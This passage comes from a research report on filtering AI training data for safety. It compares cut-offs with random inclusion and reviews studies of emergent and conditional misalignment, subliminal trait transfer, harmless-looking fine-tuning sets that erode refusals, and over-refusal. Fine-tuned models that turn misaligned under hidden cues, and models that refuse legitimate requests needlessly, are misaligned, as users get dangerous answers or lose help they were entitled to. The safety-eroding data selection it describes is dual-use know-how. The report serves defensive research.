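The cut-off is better on both counts. Resampling gives each band as many documents as it originally had benign ones, so the filtered corpus has the same score distribution as benign text. But resampling doesn't distinguish harmful documents from benign ones within a band, so it keeps 2,400 harmful documents from band D, which the cut-off removes completely. Nait Saada and colleagues found the same contrast between copying good text and removing bad text, and a safety filter is meant to remove bad text.

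A simple theory in Mohri and colleagues' appendix points to another weakness of random thinning. Like the explanation of poisoning attacks in the previous section, it assumes that a model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training examples. Under this assumption, a filter improves the model only if it keeps wrong answers at a lower rate than right ones. The same reasoning can be applied to harmful and benign responses. Suppose 20 harmful and 80 benign documents are relevant to a prompt, and all of them are in band C. The model responds harmfully 20% of the time. If the ramp keeps a random half of the band, about 10 harmful and 40 benign documents remain, so the model still responds harmfully about 20% of the time.

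Under this theory, thinning band C changes the model's behaviour only when relevant text from other bands can replace what was removed. The theory fits broad tendencies better than rare facts.

A direct test for safety wouldn't be especially expensive, since each of Wettig and colleagues' training runs took the equivalent of 200 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a harm score instead of a quality score. They would remove the same amount of text each time, first with a cut-off and then with inclusion probabilities that fall at different rates as the score rises. With models of that size, they could use medical knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, as Rathi and Radford did.

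## Filtering fine-tuning data, where a few examples count

Fine-tuning sets often contain only thousands of examples, each a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. A few bad examples in a set that small can noticeably change how a model behaves, but the set is also small enough for people to check the filter's decisions. At a minute per example, one person could review 50 borderline examples in under an hour, or a whole set of 5,000 in about two working weeks.

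### Fifty borderline examples

Suppose 50 examples in a set of 5,000 are borderline, and the developer keeps each one with probability 0.2. On average 10 remain, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. About 97% of draws leave between 5 and 16. If the developer makes two draws, there is roughly a one in eight chance that one leaves at least twice as many as the other. With 50,000 borderline examples, the standard deviation would be only 89 on an average of 10,000, and two draws would hardly differ.

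The developer could draw exactly 10 examples each time, but the selection would still vary. If 5 of the 50 matter far more than the others, 31% of such draws include none of them and 26% include two or more. A hard threshold avoids this variation because it always keeps the same examples.

Training itself adds variation under either rule. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which an automated auditor found and removed one unsafe example from a set of 1,200. One of the three models retrained without it behaved unsafely 27.8% of the time, up from 8.8%. Removing an unsafe example is very unlikely to have caused this increase, which the paper treats as a sign of how much training runs vary.

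He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned a chat model on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples. Over five runs, the model complied with 13% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. With that much variation, a developer would need nearly 50 runs of each filtering rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, which is much more work than reading the 50 borderline examples.

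### How many bad examples it takes

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can begin behaving badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this *emergent misalignment* in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) varied the share of bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. The OpenAI team also found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on text by morally questionable characters. This "toxic persona" became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model's own answers still showed no misalignment.

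Wang and colleagues think that models learn such characters in pretraining. Bad advice is easier to predict when a bad character is speaking, so training on it strengthens that character, which affects the model's other answers.

Despite these results, a random filter may have to do more than bring the share of bad examples below some safe level, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, then tested them on standard questions such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

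They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code, which resembled the bad training examples. The misalignment returned:

| Insecure code in the training set | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

A random filter would have to keep only about one bad example in 36 to cut the share of insecure code from 90% to 20%. Based on this table, that cut would lower GPT-4o's rate by about a tenth and GPT-4.1's by just over a quarter. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the examples were bad. On certain questions, the rate was highest at intermediate shares, so removing some of the bad examples could make those answers worse.

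The kind of harmless data in the mixture probably matters too. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, and saw mild misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the mixture was insecure. Dubiński and colleagues' chat examples may have taught their models to behave well in ordinary conversation without removing the insecure code's effect in coding contexts.

The same happened when the good and bad examples looked alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. A classifier that consistently misses one kind of harmful example could leave a similar pattern in a training set, and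 an ordinary safety test probably wouldn't reveal it.

Adding good data afterwards has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment they could measure in their insecure-code model. But Dubiński and colleagues found that, even after further training on 10,000 examples of good chat, models could still misbehave on prompts with coding cues.

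Other experiments also show that the share of bad examples is only part of the explanation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed unrelated chat with bad financial, medical or sports advice, and found that the type of advice mattered far more than whether chat was included. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. A developer who compares cut-offs only by that rate could therefore miss a change in the kind of harm.

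### Which bad examples do the damage

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether some bad examples do more damage than others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed a fifth of the examples in different ways and retrained. They trained 12 models for each filtered set, which makes these results more reliable than most.

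One set of filters used an estimate of each example's *influence*, meaning how much training on it contributes to misaligned answers. The estimate compares the direction in which training on the example would change the model's parameters with the direction that would make misaligned answers more likely. The more closely the two directions agree, the higher the influence. Another set of filters used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and responses.

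| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Random removal made no difference, which is unsurprising because the remaining examples were still all bad advice. Even a random 5% of the examples, about 300, was enough to make a model as misaligned as the full set did. But models trained on different selections of 5% gave misaligned answers from 20% to 60% of the time, so a developer who draws a few borderline examples at random is leaving that difference to chance.

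WildGuard correctly marked every example as harmful, but its scores were little help in predicting which of them would do the most damage. In a further test where half of the examples were good advice, WildGuard scored a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the influence estimates. Filtering by influence still worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard, so the more accurate classifier wasn't the better filter, as with Chen and colleagues' weapons classifiers.

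Paulo and colleagues had to train a misaligned model before they could calculate influence scores, and the scores worked best for that same model. The most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, so a developer can't simply score a dataset once and reuse the scores for other models.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a faster method in *Concept Influence*. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", then measure how strongly each training example activates it. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for standard influence estimates. In many of their tests, this method and a similar shortcut filtered about as well as the standard estimates.

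### Harmless examples that weaken safety

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when every example looks harmless, as Friedrich and colleagues found with image models. He and colleagues showed in 2024 that the choice of harmless examples matters a great deal. They took Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and used keywords to remove anything openly harmful. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with strong safety training, on various sets of 100 examples:

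| The 100 training examples | Harmful requests answered | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |
| Random mathematics questions | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Harmless examples most similar to harmful ones | 71.0% | 2.0 |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% | 3.0 |

To find the examples in the fourth row, He and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on each Alpaca example with its activity on ten harmful ones. All of the top selections had answers written as lists. The researchers suggest that lists may teach the model to start with "1." instead of an apology, and the first few words of an answer seem to determine whether a model refuses.

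Their other method used the directions of parameter change. If *g*(*z*) is the direction in which training on example *z* moves the model, and *g*ₕ and *g*ₛ are the average directions for harmful and safe answers to the same requests, the score is

*g*(*z*)·*g*ₕ − *g*(*z*)·*g*ₛ.

A model fine-tuned on the 100 highest-scoring examples answered 66.5% of harmful requests, compared with 3.8% for one fine-tuned on the 100 lowest-scoring examples. Without the second term in the score, the rates were 46.6% for the highest-scoring examples and 53.1% for the lowest-scoring ones, so a developer who removed the high scorers would have kept examples that were at least as damaging.

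Training on only 100 similar examples is an extreme test. Fine-tuning on all of Alpaca led the model to answer 34.6% of harmful requests. Still, an ordinary content filter would have passed all of these sets except the openly harmful one.

*Subliminal learning* is even harder to filter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

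Later experiments extended this to more natural data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) transmitted animal preferences through eight new kinds of task, after word matching and a language model had both screened the data for references to the animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases of ordinary text. A teacher's liking for dolphins raised the student's preference for them by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), methods that trace behaviour to individual training examples don't reliably solve the problem either.

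However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and not with full fine-tuning, which trains all the model's parameters. Its strength depended on the size of the add-on and on the prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were none. The rate before training was 9%. Most of the evidence also comes from teachers and students that start from the same model.

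In such cases, neither filtering rule helps, because the score carries no information about the trait. Whether a cut-off or a random draw removes a fifth of the data, the remaining examples are just as likely to have the trait. It is more useful to decide whether to use the source at all. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

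### Smaller weights instead of removal

A developer could avoid the variation between draws by keeping all 50 borderline examples and giving each a loss weight of 0.2. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning data also weight examples, but they learn a separate weight for each one.

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) weights fine-tuning examples so that a model trained on them also does well on a trusted set of safe answers. It trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted data alone and the other on the weighted data plus the safe set. If the second copy predicts an example worse than the first, learning that example probably conflicts with staying safe, so *SEAL* lowers its weight.

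SEAL then uses the weights only to rank the examples, makes a hard cut, and trains on the top-ranked share. Shen and colleagues tested it on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained on everything. The table gives the gain on safety questions in percentage points. SEAL's gain is a range because they tried two small models for learning the weights.

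| Share of examples kept | SEAL | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.7 to 19.1 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 14.2 to 14.5 | 15.2 |

Fine-tuning on a random fifth of the data was as safe as fine-tuning on the best-ranked fifth, probably because a model loses less of its earlier safety training when it is fine-tuned on less data. The ranking helped only when the filter kept most of the data, which is how a developer would normally want to use it.

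*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of removing examples and giving them smaller weights for safety. Its method, SOT, gives higher weights to examples that resemble a small safe set and lower weights to those that resemble a harmful set. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, and used the same learned weights in different ways. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1 and helpfulness up to 5.

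| Training data | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, equal weights | 0.426 | 3.764 |
| Random 80%, equal weights | 0.360 | 3.753 |
| All examples, learned weights | 0.377 | 3.745 |
| Top 80%, equal weights | 0.205 | 3.834 |
| Top 80%, learned weights | 0.197 | 3.895 |

Nearly all of the reduction in harmfulness came from the cut. Removing 1,000 examples when only 500 are harmful means losing at least 500 harmless ones, but this didn't reduce helpfulness. The weights alone did no better than random selection, which leaves the share of harmful examples at 10%. Across the five tasks the researchers tested this model on, random selection changed harmfulness by −0.07 to +0.08, so an improvement of 0.05 from the weights could easily be chance.

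The test may understate how well weighting can work, though. The paper's formula for the final training weights applies an exponential to numbers that add up to 1 across the dataset. With thousands of examples, most of those numbers are close to 0, so their exponentials are close to 1. As written, the formula gives harmful and harmless examples almost the same weight. A method that gave harmful examples weights much closer to 0 would work more like a hard threshold.

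Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, argue for weighting examples because this avoids thresholds that someone has to tune by hand. Their method, BDS, learns the weights during fine-tuning and adds random noise to each update, so the final weights are one sample from a range of plausible ones. In their tests, BDS kept harmfulness low whether none or all of the data was harmful. In the SOT researchers' tests on Llama, BDS cut harmfulness from 0.403 to 0.132 on a mathematics task but raised it from 0.426 to 0.648 on general instructions.

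Learned weights can also change in the wrong direction. *Antibody* gives low weights to examples to which a safety-trained model assigns low probability. But if some harmful examples still affect the model, it assigns higher probability to similar examples, and their weights rise. The method therefore adds a step before fine-tuning that is meant to keep those weights low.

The SEAL and SOT teams also tested DSIR, the random selection method that Xie and colleagues designed for text quality. In the SOT tests, DSIR reduced harmfulness on general instructions to 0.235, not far behind SOT, while SEAL did no better than uniform random selection. In Shen and colleagues' SEAL tests, which used a similar Llama model, SEAL did much better than DSIR on a set of harmful requests, and DSIR did slightly worse than uniform random selection. Each team found its own method best, so these rankings should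 be treated with some caution. Neither team used its own scores to compare a hard cutoff with a random draw.

### Borderline requests and over-refusal

Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually with examples of such requests and suitable answers. The borderline cases are often legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A filter that scores only the prompt may remove these along with the harmful ones, even if their answers are what the developer wants.

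Models tuned without enough such examples tend to refuse too much. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety tuning pushed the refusal rate for harmless but toxic-sounding prompts above 20%, and the tendency appeared early in training. The paper's explanation is that learning to refuse one prompt makes the model more likely to refuse similar ones. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless questions.

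*STAR-1* (2025) gives a rough idea of the effect of including borderline requests. It trained two reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples, then repeated the training with up to 915 extra examples of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. On average, the models went from answering 68.9% of borderline test questions properly to answering 78.1%, while their safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

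Whether that is a good trade depends on who uses the model. If harmless lookalikes and harmful requests are equally common, the extra examples are worthwhile as long as an unsafe answer is less than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the lookalikes are ten times as common, that limit rises to about 25 times.

How well the examples match the problem matters more than how many there are. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identified the features of harmful training prompts that set off refusals, then generated 248 harmless examples that shared them. Training on these examples reduced needless refusals more than training on about 22,000 general instructions did. A random filter that kept each of the 248 with probability 0.2 would leave about 50, and might remove every example of some triggers.

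Developers can also rewrite the answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split safety answers into the refusal and the explanation of what is wrong with the request. Training on only the explanations reduced false refusals and rarely made the models less safe. Training on stock refusal phrases seems to make a model react to superficial features of a prompt, while the explanations give it more meaningful content to learn from. If there are only a few hundred borderline requests, people can check or rewrite every answer.

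## What audits and disclosures show about filters in use

A filter removes too many documents from a web corpus for people to read them all, as they could with the borderline examples in a small fine-tuning set. Developers have to check samples, and what they can learn depends on which documents they sample.

### An audit of flagged documents only

An audit of the classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that few of the documents rated severe were actually severe. The classifier scored documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and the project treated scores of 3 or more as harmful. For the audit, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored samples of 975 documents that had scored 5 and 1,000 that had scored 3 or 4.

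| Classifier's score | Share of corpus | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% scored lower |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% scored lower |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.7% scored 5 again, 61% scored 0 or 1 |

Only 15% of the documents in the first row kept a harmful score. The other two rows are less clear, because a document that dropped from 4 or 5 might still have scored 3. A filter with its cut-off at 3 would have a precision of about 10% if none of these doubtful documents are harmful and about 38% if all of them are. In either case, if Claude's scores are right, most of what the filter would remove is harmless.

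The audit can't show how much harmful text the classifier missed, because both samples came from flagged documents. The filter's recall is between 32% and 65% if one in 100 unflagged documents is harmful, and between 83% and 95% if one in 1,000 is. The team could tell these cases apart by labelling 1,000 random unflagged documents, which would contain about ten harmful ones in the first case and about one in the second. The stratified audit described earlier includes such a sample.

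The project also trained a filtered model for comparison. To keep the training batches identical, the team left the flagged documents in place but excluded their tokens, 5.5% of the total, from the training loss.

The filter made little difference. The filtered 1.7-billion-parameter model chose the action that fitted the project's written principles in 30% of test scenarios, compared with 26% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. The margins of error overlapped. In a separate test of AI dilemmas, the two models chose risky actions about equally often. The 3-billion-parameter versions of both models resisted *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) less well than models trained with the project's written reflections. These results are weak evidence about how a more precise filter would perform, because most of the excluded text was probably harmless.

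Another variant kept the reflections but ignored the prediction errors on the harmful documents. It did about as well as the unfiltered model on the test of principles, while the full method scored 37%. The reflections seem to have worked better when the model also learned from the documents they discussed, although the team trained each variant only once.

### Whose text the filters remove

The original filter for C4, the web collection that Longpre and colleagues later used, applied a hard threshold by removing every page that contained even one word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the blocklist, using a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

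Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, similarly found that the blocklist reduced the number of C4 documents classified as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole collection shrank by less than 8%. Most of the 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

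These counts are rough because the dialect classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers of African American Language checked samples of the documents it had identified. Even in the score range where it did best, they found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, so some of the 37% was probably spam.

Deas and colleagues found that the blocklist also changed how often features of the dialect appeared in the remaining text. Leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common afterwards. A model trained on the filtered text would therefore learn from a smaller and less typical sample of the dialect.

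Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that methods for making a model's output less toxic also made the model less useful for African American English and for text mentioning minority groups. They traced this to toxicity datasets, where harmless features of language can be associated with a toxic label. A classifier trained on such data could bring the same mistakes into a training-data filter.

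*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters for image-generation prompts by rewriting prompts in several dialects while preserving their meaning. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Rewriting the prompts raised the average score by 0.14 for African American English and 0.23 for Chicano English, which pushed more harmless prompts over the fixed cut-off. But the error rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect.

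Filters can be as sensitive to a text's topic as to its dialect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filtering methods they found. The filters reduced harmful content but also worsened the under-representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four pretraining filters on web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the sexual word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Because these rates cover only flagged sentences, they don't show what share of all text about each group the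 filters would remove.

Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. However, the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them. The figure isn't weighted to correct for this, so it can't be applied to all flagged text.

Stranisci and colleagues also checked what the filters had missed, which the audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did not do. They ran three *guardrails*, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same documents. One guardrail put 2,948 of these sentences, or about 1.1%, in its category for toxicity and harmful representation, which three of the four filters also target. The rate may be lower in ordinary web text, since every document in the study contained at least one flagged sentence.

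### Setting a cut-off for each language

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) found in *FineWeb2* that the same cut-off can also have very different effects in different languages. Their evidence concerns text quality, not safety, and comes from building a web collection that covers more than 1,000 languages. They used a program to identify each page's language and kept pages whose confidence score was above a cut-off. Earlier projects had used one cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.7, for every language.

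Penedo and colleagues trained models on nine languages, using a range of cut-offs for the language-identification program's confidence score. Arabic and Russian did best with cut-offs above 0.8, while Swahili did best at about 0.3, which already removed almost 65% of its pages. The program gives some languages lower scores, partly because they resemble others. The team therefore set each language's cut-off at one standard deviation below its median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

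They also compared five ways of adapting the limits in English quality rules, such as how much repetition a page may contain. The table applies the same methods to made-up harm scores. In English, the scores have a mean of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.10 and a median of 0.08, and a cut-off at 0.40 removes 2% of documents. In the second language, the mean is 0.20, the standard deviation 0.15 and the median 0.16.

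| Method | What stays the same | Cut-off in the second language |
|---|---|---|
| English | The cut-off itself | 0.40 |
| MeanStd | Its distance from the mean, in standard deviations | 0.65 |
| MedianRatio | Its ratio to the median | 0.80 |
| Quantile | The share removed | The score that removes 2% |
| 10Tail | Nothing; it always removes a tenth of a reference text | The score that removes 10% |

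After training 207 models, Penedo and colleagues chose a different method for each of three groups of rules. 10Tail and Quantile each worked best for one group of quality rules, with cut-offs calculated from Wikipedia where possible. MeanStd worked best for the repetition rules.

None of these methods is safe to copy directly for harm scores, because they use only the distribution of scores. If scores are higher in the second language because it really has more harmful text, MeanStd and MedianRatio would raise the cut-off and let more of that text through. Quantile would remove the same share as in English, regardless of how much of the text was harmful.

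Calculating the cut-off from trusted text is more promising. A developer could collect harmless documents in each language and set that language's cut-off to remove 1% of them. Each language would then lose roughly the same share of harmless text, but more harmful text would remain in languages where the classifier was less accurate. If the developer instead wanted to remove every document whose chance of being harmful exceeded a fixed level, they would need a sample of labelled documents near the cut-off in each language.

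### Would random inclusion reduce these losses?

Probabilistic inclusion mostly spreads such losses over more documents, because the inclusion probability depends on the same biased score. Suppose the classifier scores 1,000 harmless documents in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect that it scores too high. Using the score bands of the example corpus, suppose 940 of the standard English documents fall in bands A and B, 40 in C, 18 in D and 2 in E, while 600 of the dialect documents fall in A and B, 250 in C, 130 in D and 20 in E.

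| Rule | Standard documents removed | Dialect documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.4 | 60 | 400 |
| Cut-off at 0.6 | 20 | 150 |
| Ramp | 38 | 262 |
| Cut-off with the ramp's total benign loss | 39 | 270 |
| Cut-off at 0.6 for standard English, 0.8 for the dialect | 20 | 20 |

The cut-off at 0.4 removes similar shares to C4's blocklist. The ramp removes fewer dialect documents than the 0.4 cut-off, but far more than the cut-off at 0.6. The fourth row is a fairer comparison because it uses the cut-off from the theory section that matches the ramp's benign loss across the whole corpus. The ramp keeps only about eight more dialect documents than this cut-off.

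The ramp keeps about 13 of the dialect's 130 harmless documents in band D, while every cut-off except the separate one for the dialect removes all 130. As with the safety data sheets earlier, the ramp saves a few examples of text that the classifier misjudges, but it also lets in harmful documents.

Separate cut-offs solve the problem more directly, if the developer can tell which documents are in the dialect. This is fairly easy for a language such as Arabic. It is much harder for African American Language, as the native speakers' checks showed. A developer who used an unreliable dialect label might loosen the filter mainly for spam.

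### How OpenAI rebalanced the images for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes another way to deal with uneven losses. DALL·E 2 generates images from text, and its training data included hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To remove graphic violence and sexual content, OpenAI trained classifiers on a few hundred labelled examples of each category, then improved them with more labels.

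OpenAI had people label images that its classifiers had flagged, which helped to reduce false positives. To find missed images, it trained hundreds of versions of the classifiers on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled data for similar images and had people label those. This is a good way to find more mistakes, but it can't show how common they are, because the images chosen for labelling aren't a random sample.

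OpenAI set the cut-offs to catch as much harmful content as possible, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget something it has learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, but for the prompt "a ceo" it produced almost only men, whereas the unfiltered model produced a smaller majority of men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the training captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

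OpenAI uses a dataset of images, half of cats and half of dogs, to illustrate how it corrects for uneven filtering. If a filter removes 50% of the cat images and 75% of the dog images, only a third of the remaining images show dogs. Doubling the training loss on each dog image restores the balance.

To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each remaining image *x* then got the weight

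*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*).

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered set, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Because the classifier trains on equal numbers of images from both sets, the weight measures how much more common such images were before filtering. If the filter kept a share π(*x*) of images like *x*, and a share *r* of all images, the weight is

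*w*(*x*) = *r*/π(*x*).

This is the Horvitz–Thompson weight multiplied by a constant, but π(*x*) is now the share of a whole category that the filter kept. For the cats and dogs, *r* is 0.375, so each cat gets a weight of 0.75 and each dog 1.5.

The method works only if the second classifier is fairly crude. If it learned the filter's exact rule, it would give every remaining image the same weight, because each one had been certain to pass the filter, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, so that it would capture only broad categories.

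After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its images were much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown bias. The weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values, one lower and the other higher. OpenAI lists the two words in inconsistent order, so it is unclear which was higher.

These weights apply only to images still in the dataset, because a removed image has no loss to multiply. They make permitted images of women, such as office portraits, count more in training to compensate for the missing ones. By contrast, 1/π weights on a ramp would also amplify harmful documents.

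However, weighting the remaining images can magnify the filter's misses. Suppose the filter removes 750 of 1,000 beach photographs and misses 5 sexual images among the 250 it keeps. With weights of about 4, those 5 images would influence training about as much as 20 unweighted images. OpenAI's check of caption words wouldn't reveal this, so a developer should search the most heavily weighted images for misses before training.

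The same approach could work for text. Based on the C4 removal rates, each remaining page in African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight of a White-aligned page. That would restore the dialect's share of the corpus, but not the grammatical features that the blocklist had made rare. To recover those, the developer would have to add back some of the harmless pages that the blocklist removed.

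For its next image model, OpenAI relied more on changing the filters themselves. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less selective and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. These changes let OpenAI use more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, though the card gives no figures for either effect.

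### What developers disclose

The table compares what developers have published about four filters. The filtered model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* was part of an experiment, while the other three models were products or public releases.

| Model | Content filtered | Cut-off | Amount removed | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Graphic violence, sexual images | Set for high recall; no value given | About 5% of images | Most removed images were permissible |
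| DALL·E 3 (2023) | Explicit sexual and violent images, some hate symbols | Less strict for broad categories; no value given | Not given | None |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) | Documents rated moderately harmful or worse | 3 out of 5 | 4.7% of documents | Many false positives; misses not measured |
| Beam (2026) | Sexual content, personal data | Not given | Not given | None |

None of these developers describes keeping a random share of the rejected data. The halved biology datasets for OpenAI's gpt-oss come closest. Developers could be using random inclusion without mentioning it, so their disclosures don't show how common the practice is.

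The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, is far more detailed about quality filtering than about safety filtering. It reports that English web text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after deduplication, 14.9 trillion after simple rules and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier. Reflection's staff also looked at samples of what each proposed rule would remove and keep before adopting it, but the section on safety filtering describes no such review.

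In Reflection's tests, a standard set of quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the web text on science, code and mathematics that the company eventually selected. The company avoided this loss by separating technical pages first and giving each subject its own rules. A safety filter could wrongly remove medical or security research in a similar way. Reviewing rejected text is useful because the total amount removed wouldn't reveal this mistake.

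Reflection also has a measure of filter efficiency that developers could adapt for safety. It divides the improvement in the average quality of the remaining text by the share of text removed, so random removal scores zero on average. For a safety filter, the improvement would be the fall in dose. In the example corpus, the cut-off at 0.6 reduces the dose by 0.71 percentage points for each 1% of documents removed. The ramp reduces it by 0.47 points, and a cut-off that removes the same number of documents as the ramp reduces it by 0.49. To calculate this for a real corpus, developers would have to audit both kept and removed documents.

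Naming the filtered category also leaves it unclear which documents were removed, because classifiers disagree about what belongs in it. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement among their three guardrails with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two systems agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Two guardrails reached 0.60 with each other, but the third reached only 0.34 with one of them and 0.30 with the other. Two companies that both say they remove "toxic content" may therefore be removing quite different documents.

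Tests of a finished model can't isolate the filter's effect. Reflection reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but the model had also gone through extensive safety training. To measure the filter's contribution, the company would need a second model trained in the same way on unfiltered data. OpenAI had such a model when it tested its image filters on GLIDE.

Outside researchers could measure what C4's blocklist removed only because they could compare versions of the collection with and without it. Penedo and colleagues also released their data from before quality filtering, so others can check the filters. Publishing removed weapons documents would be dangerous, but a developer could instead publish a table of score bands. For each band, the table would give the number of documents, the inclusion probability, the number of randomly chosen documents that people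 reviewed, and the number of those they judged harmful. Anyone could then estimate the filter's precision, recall and benign loss, whether the developer used a hard threshold or probabilistic inclusion.
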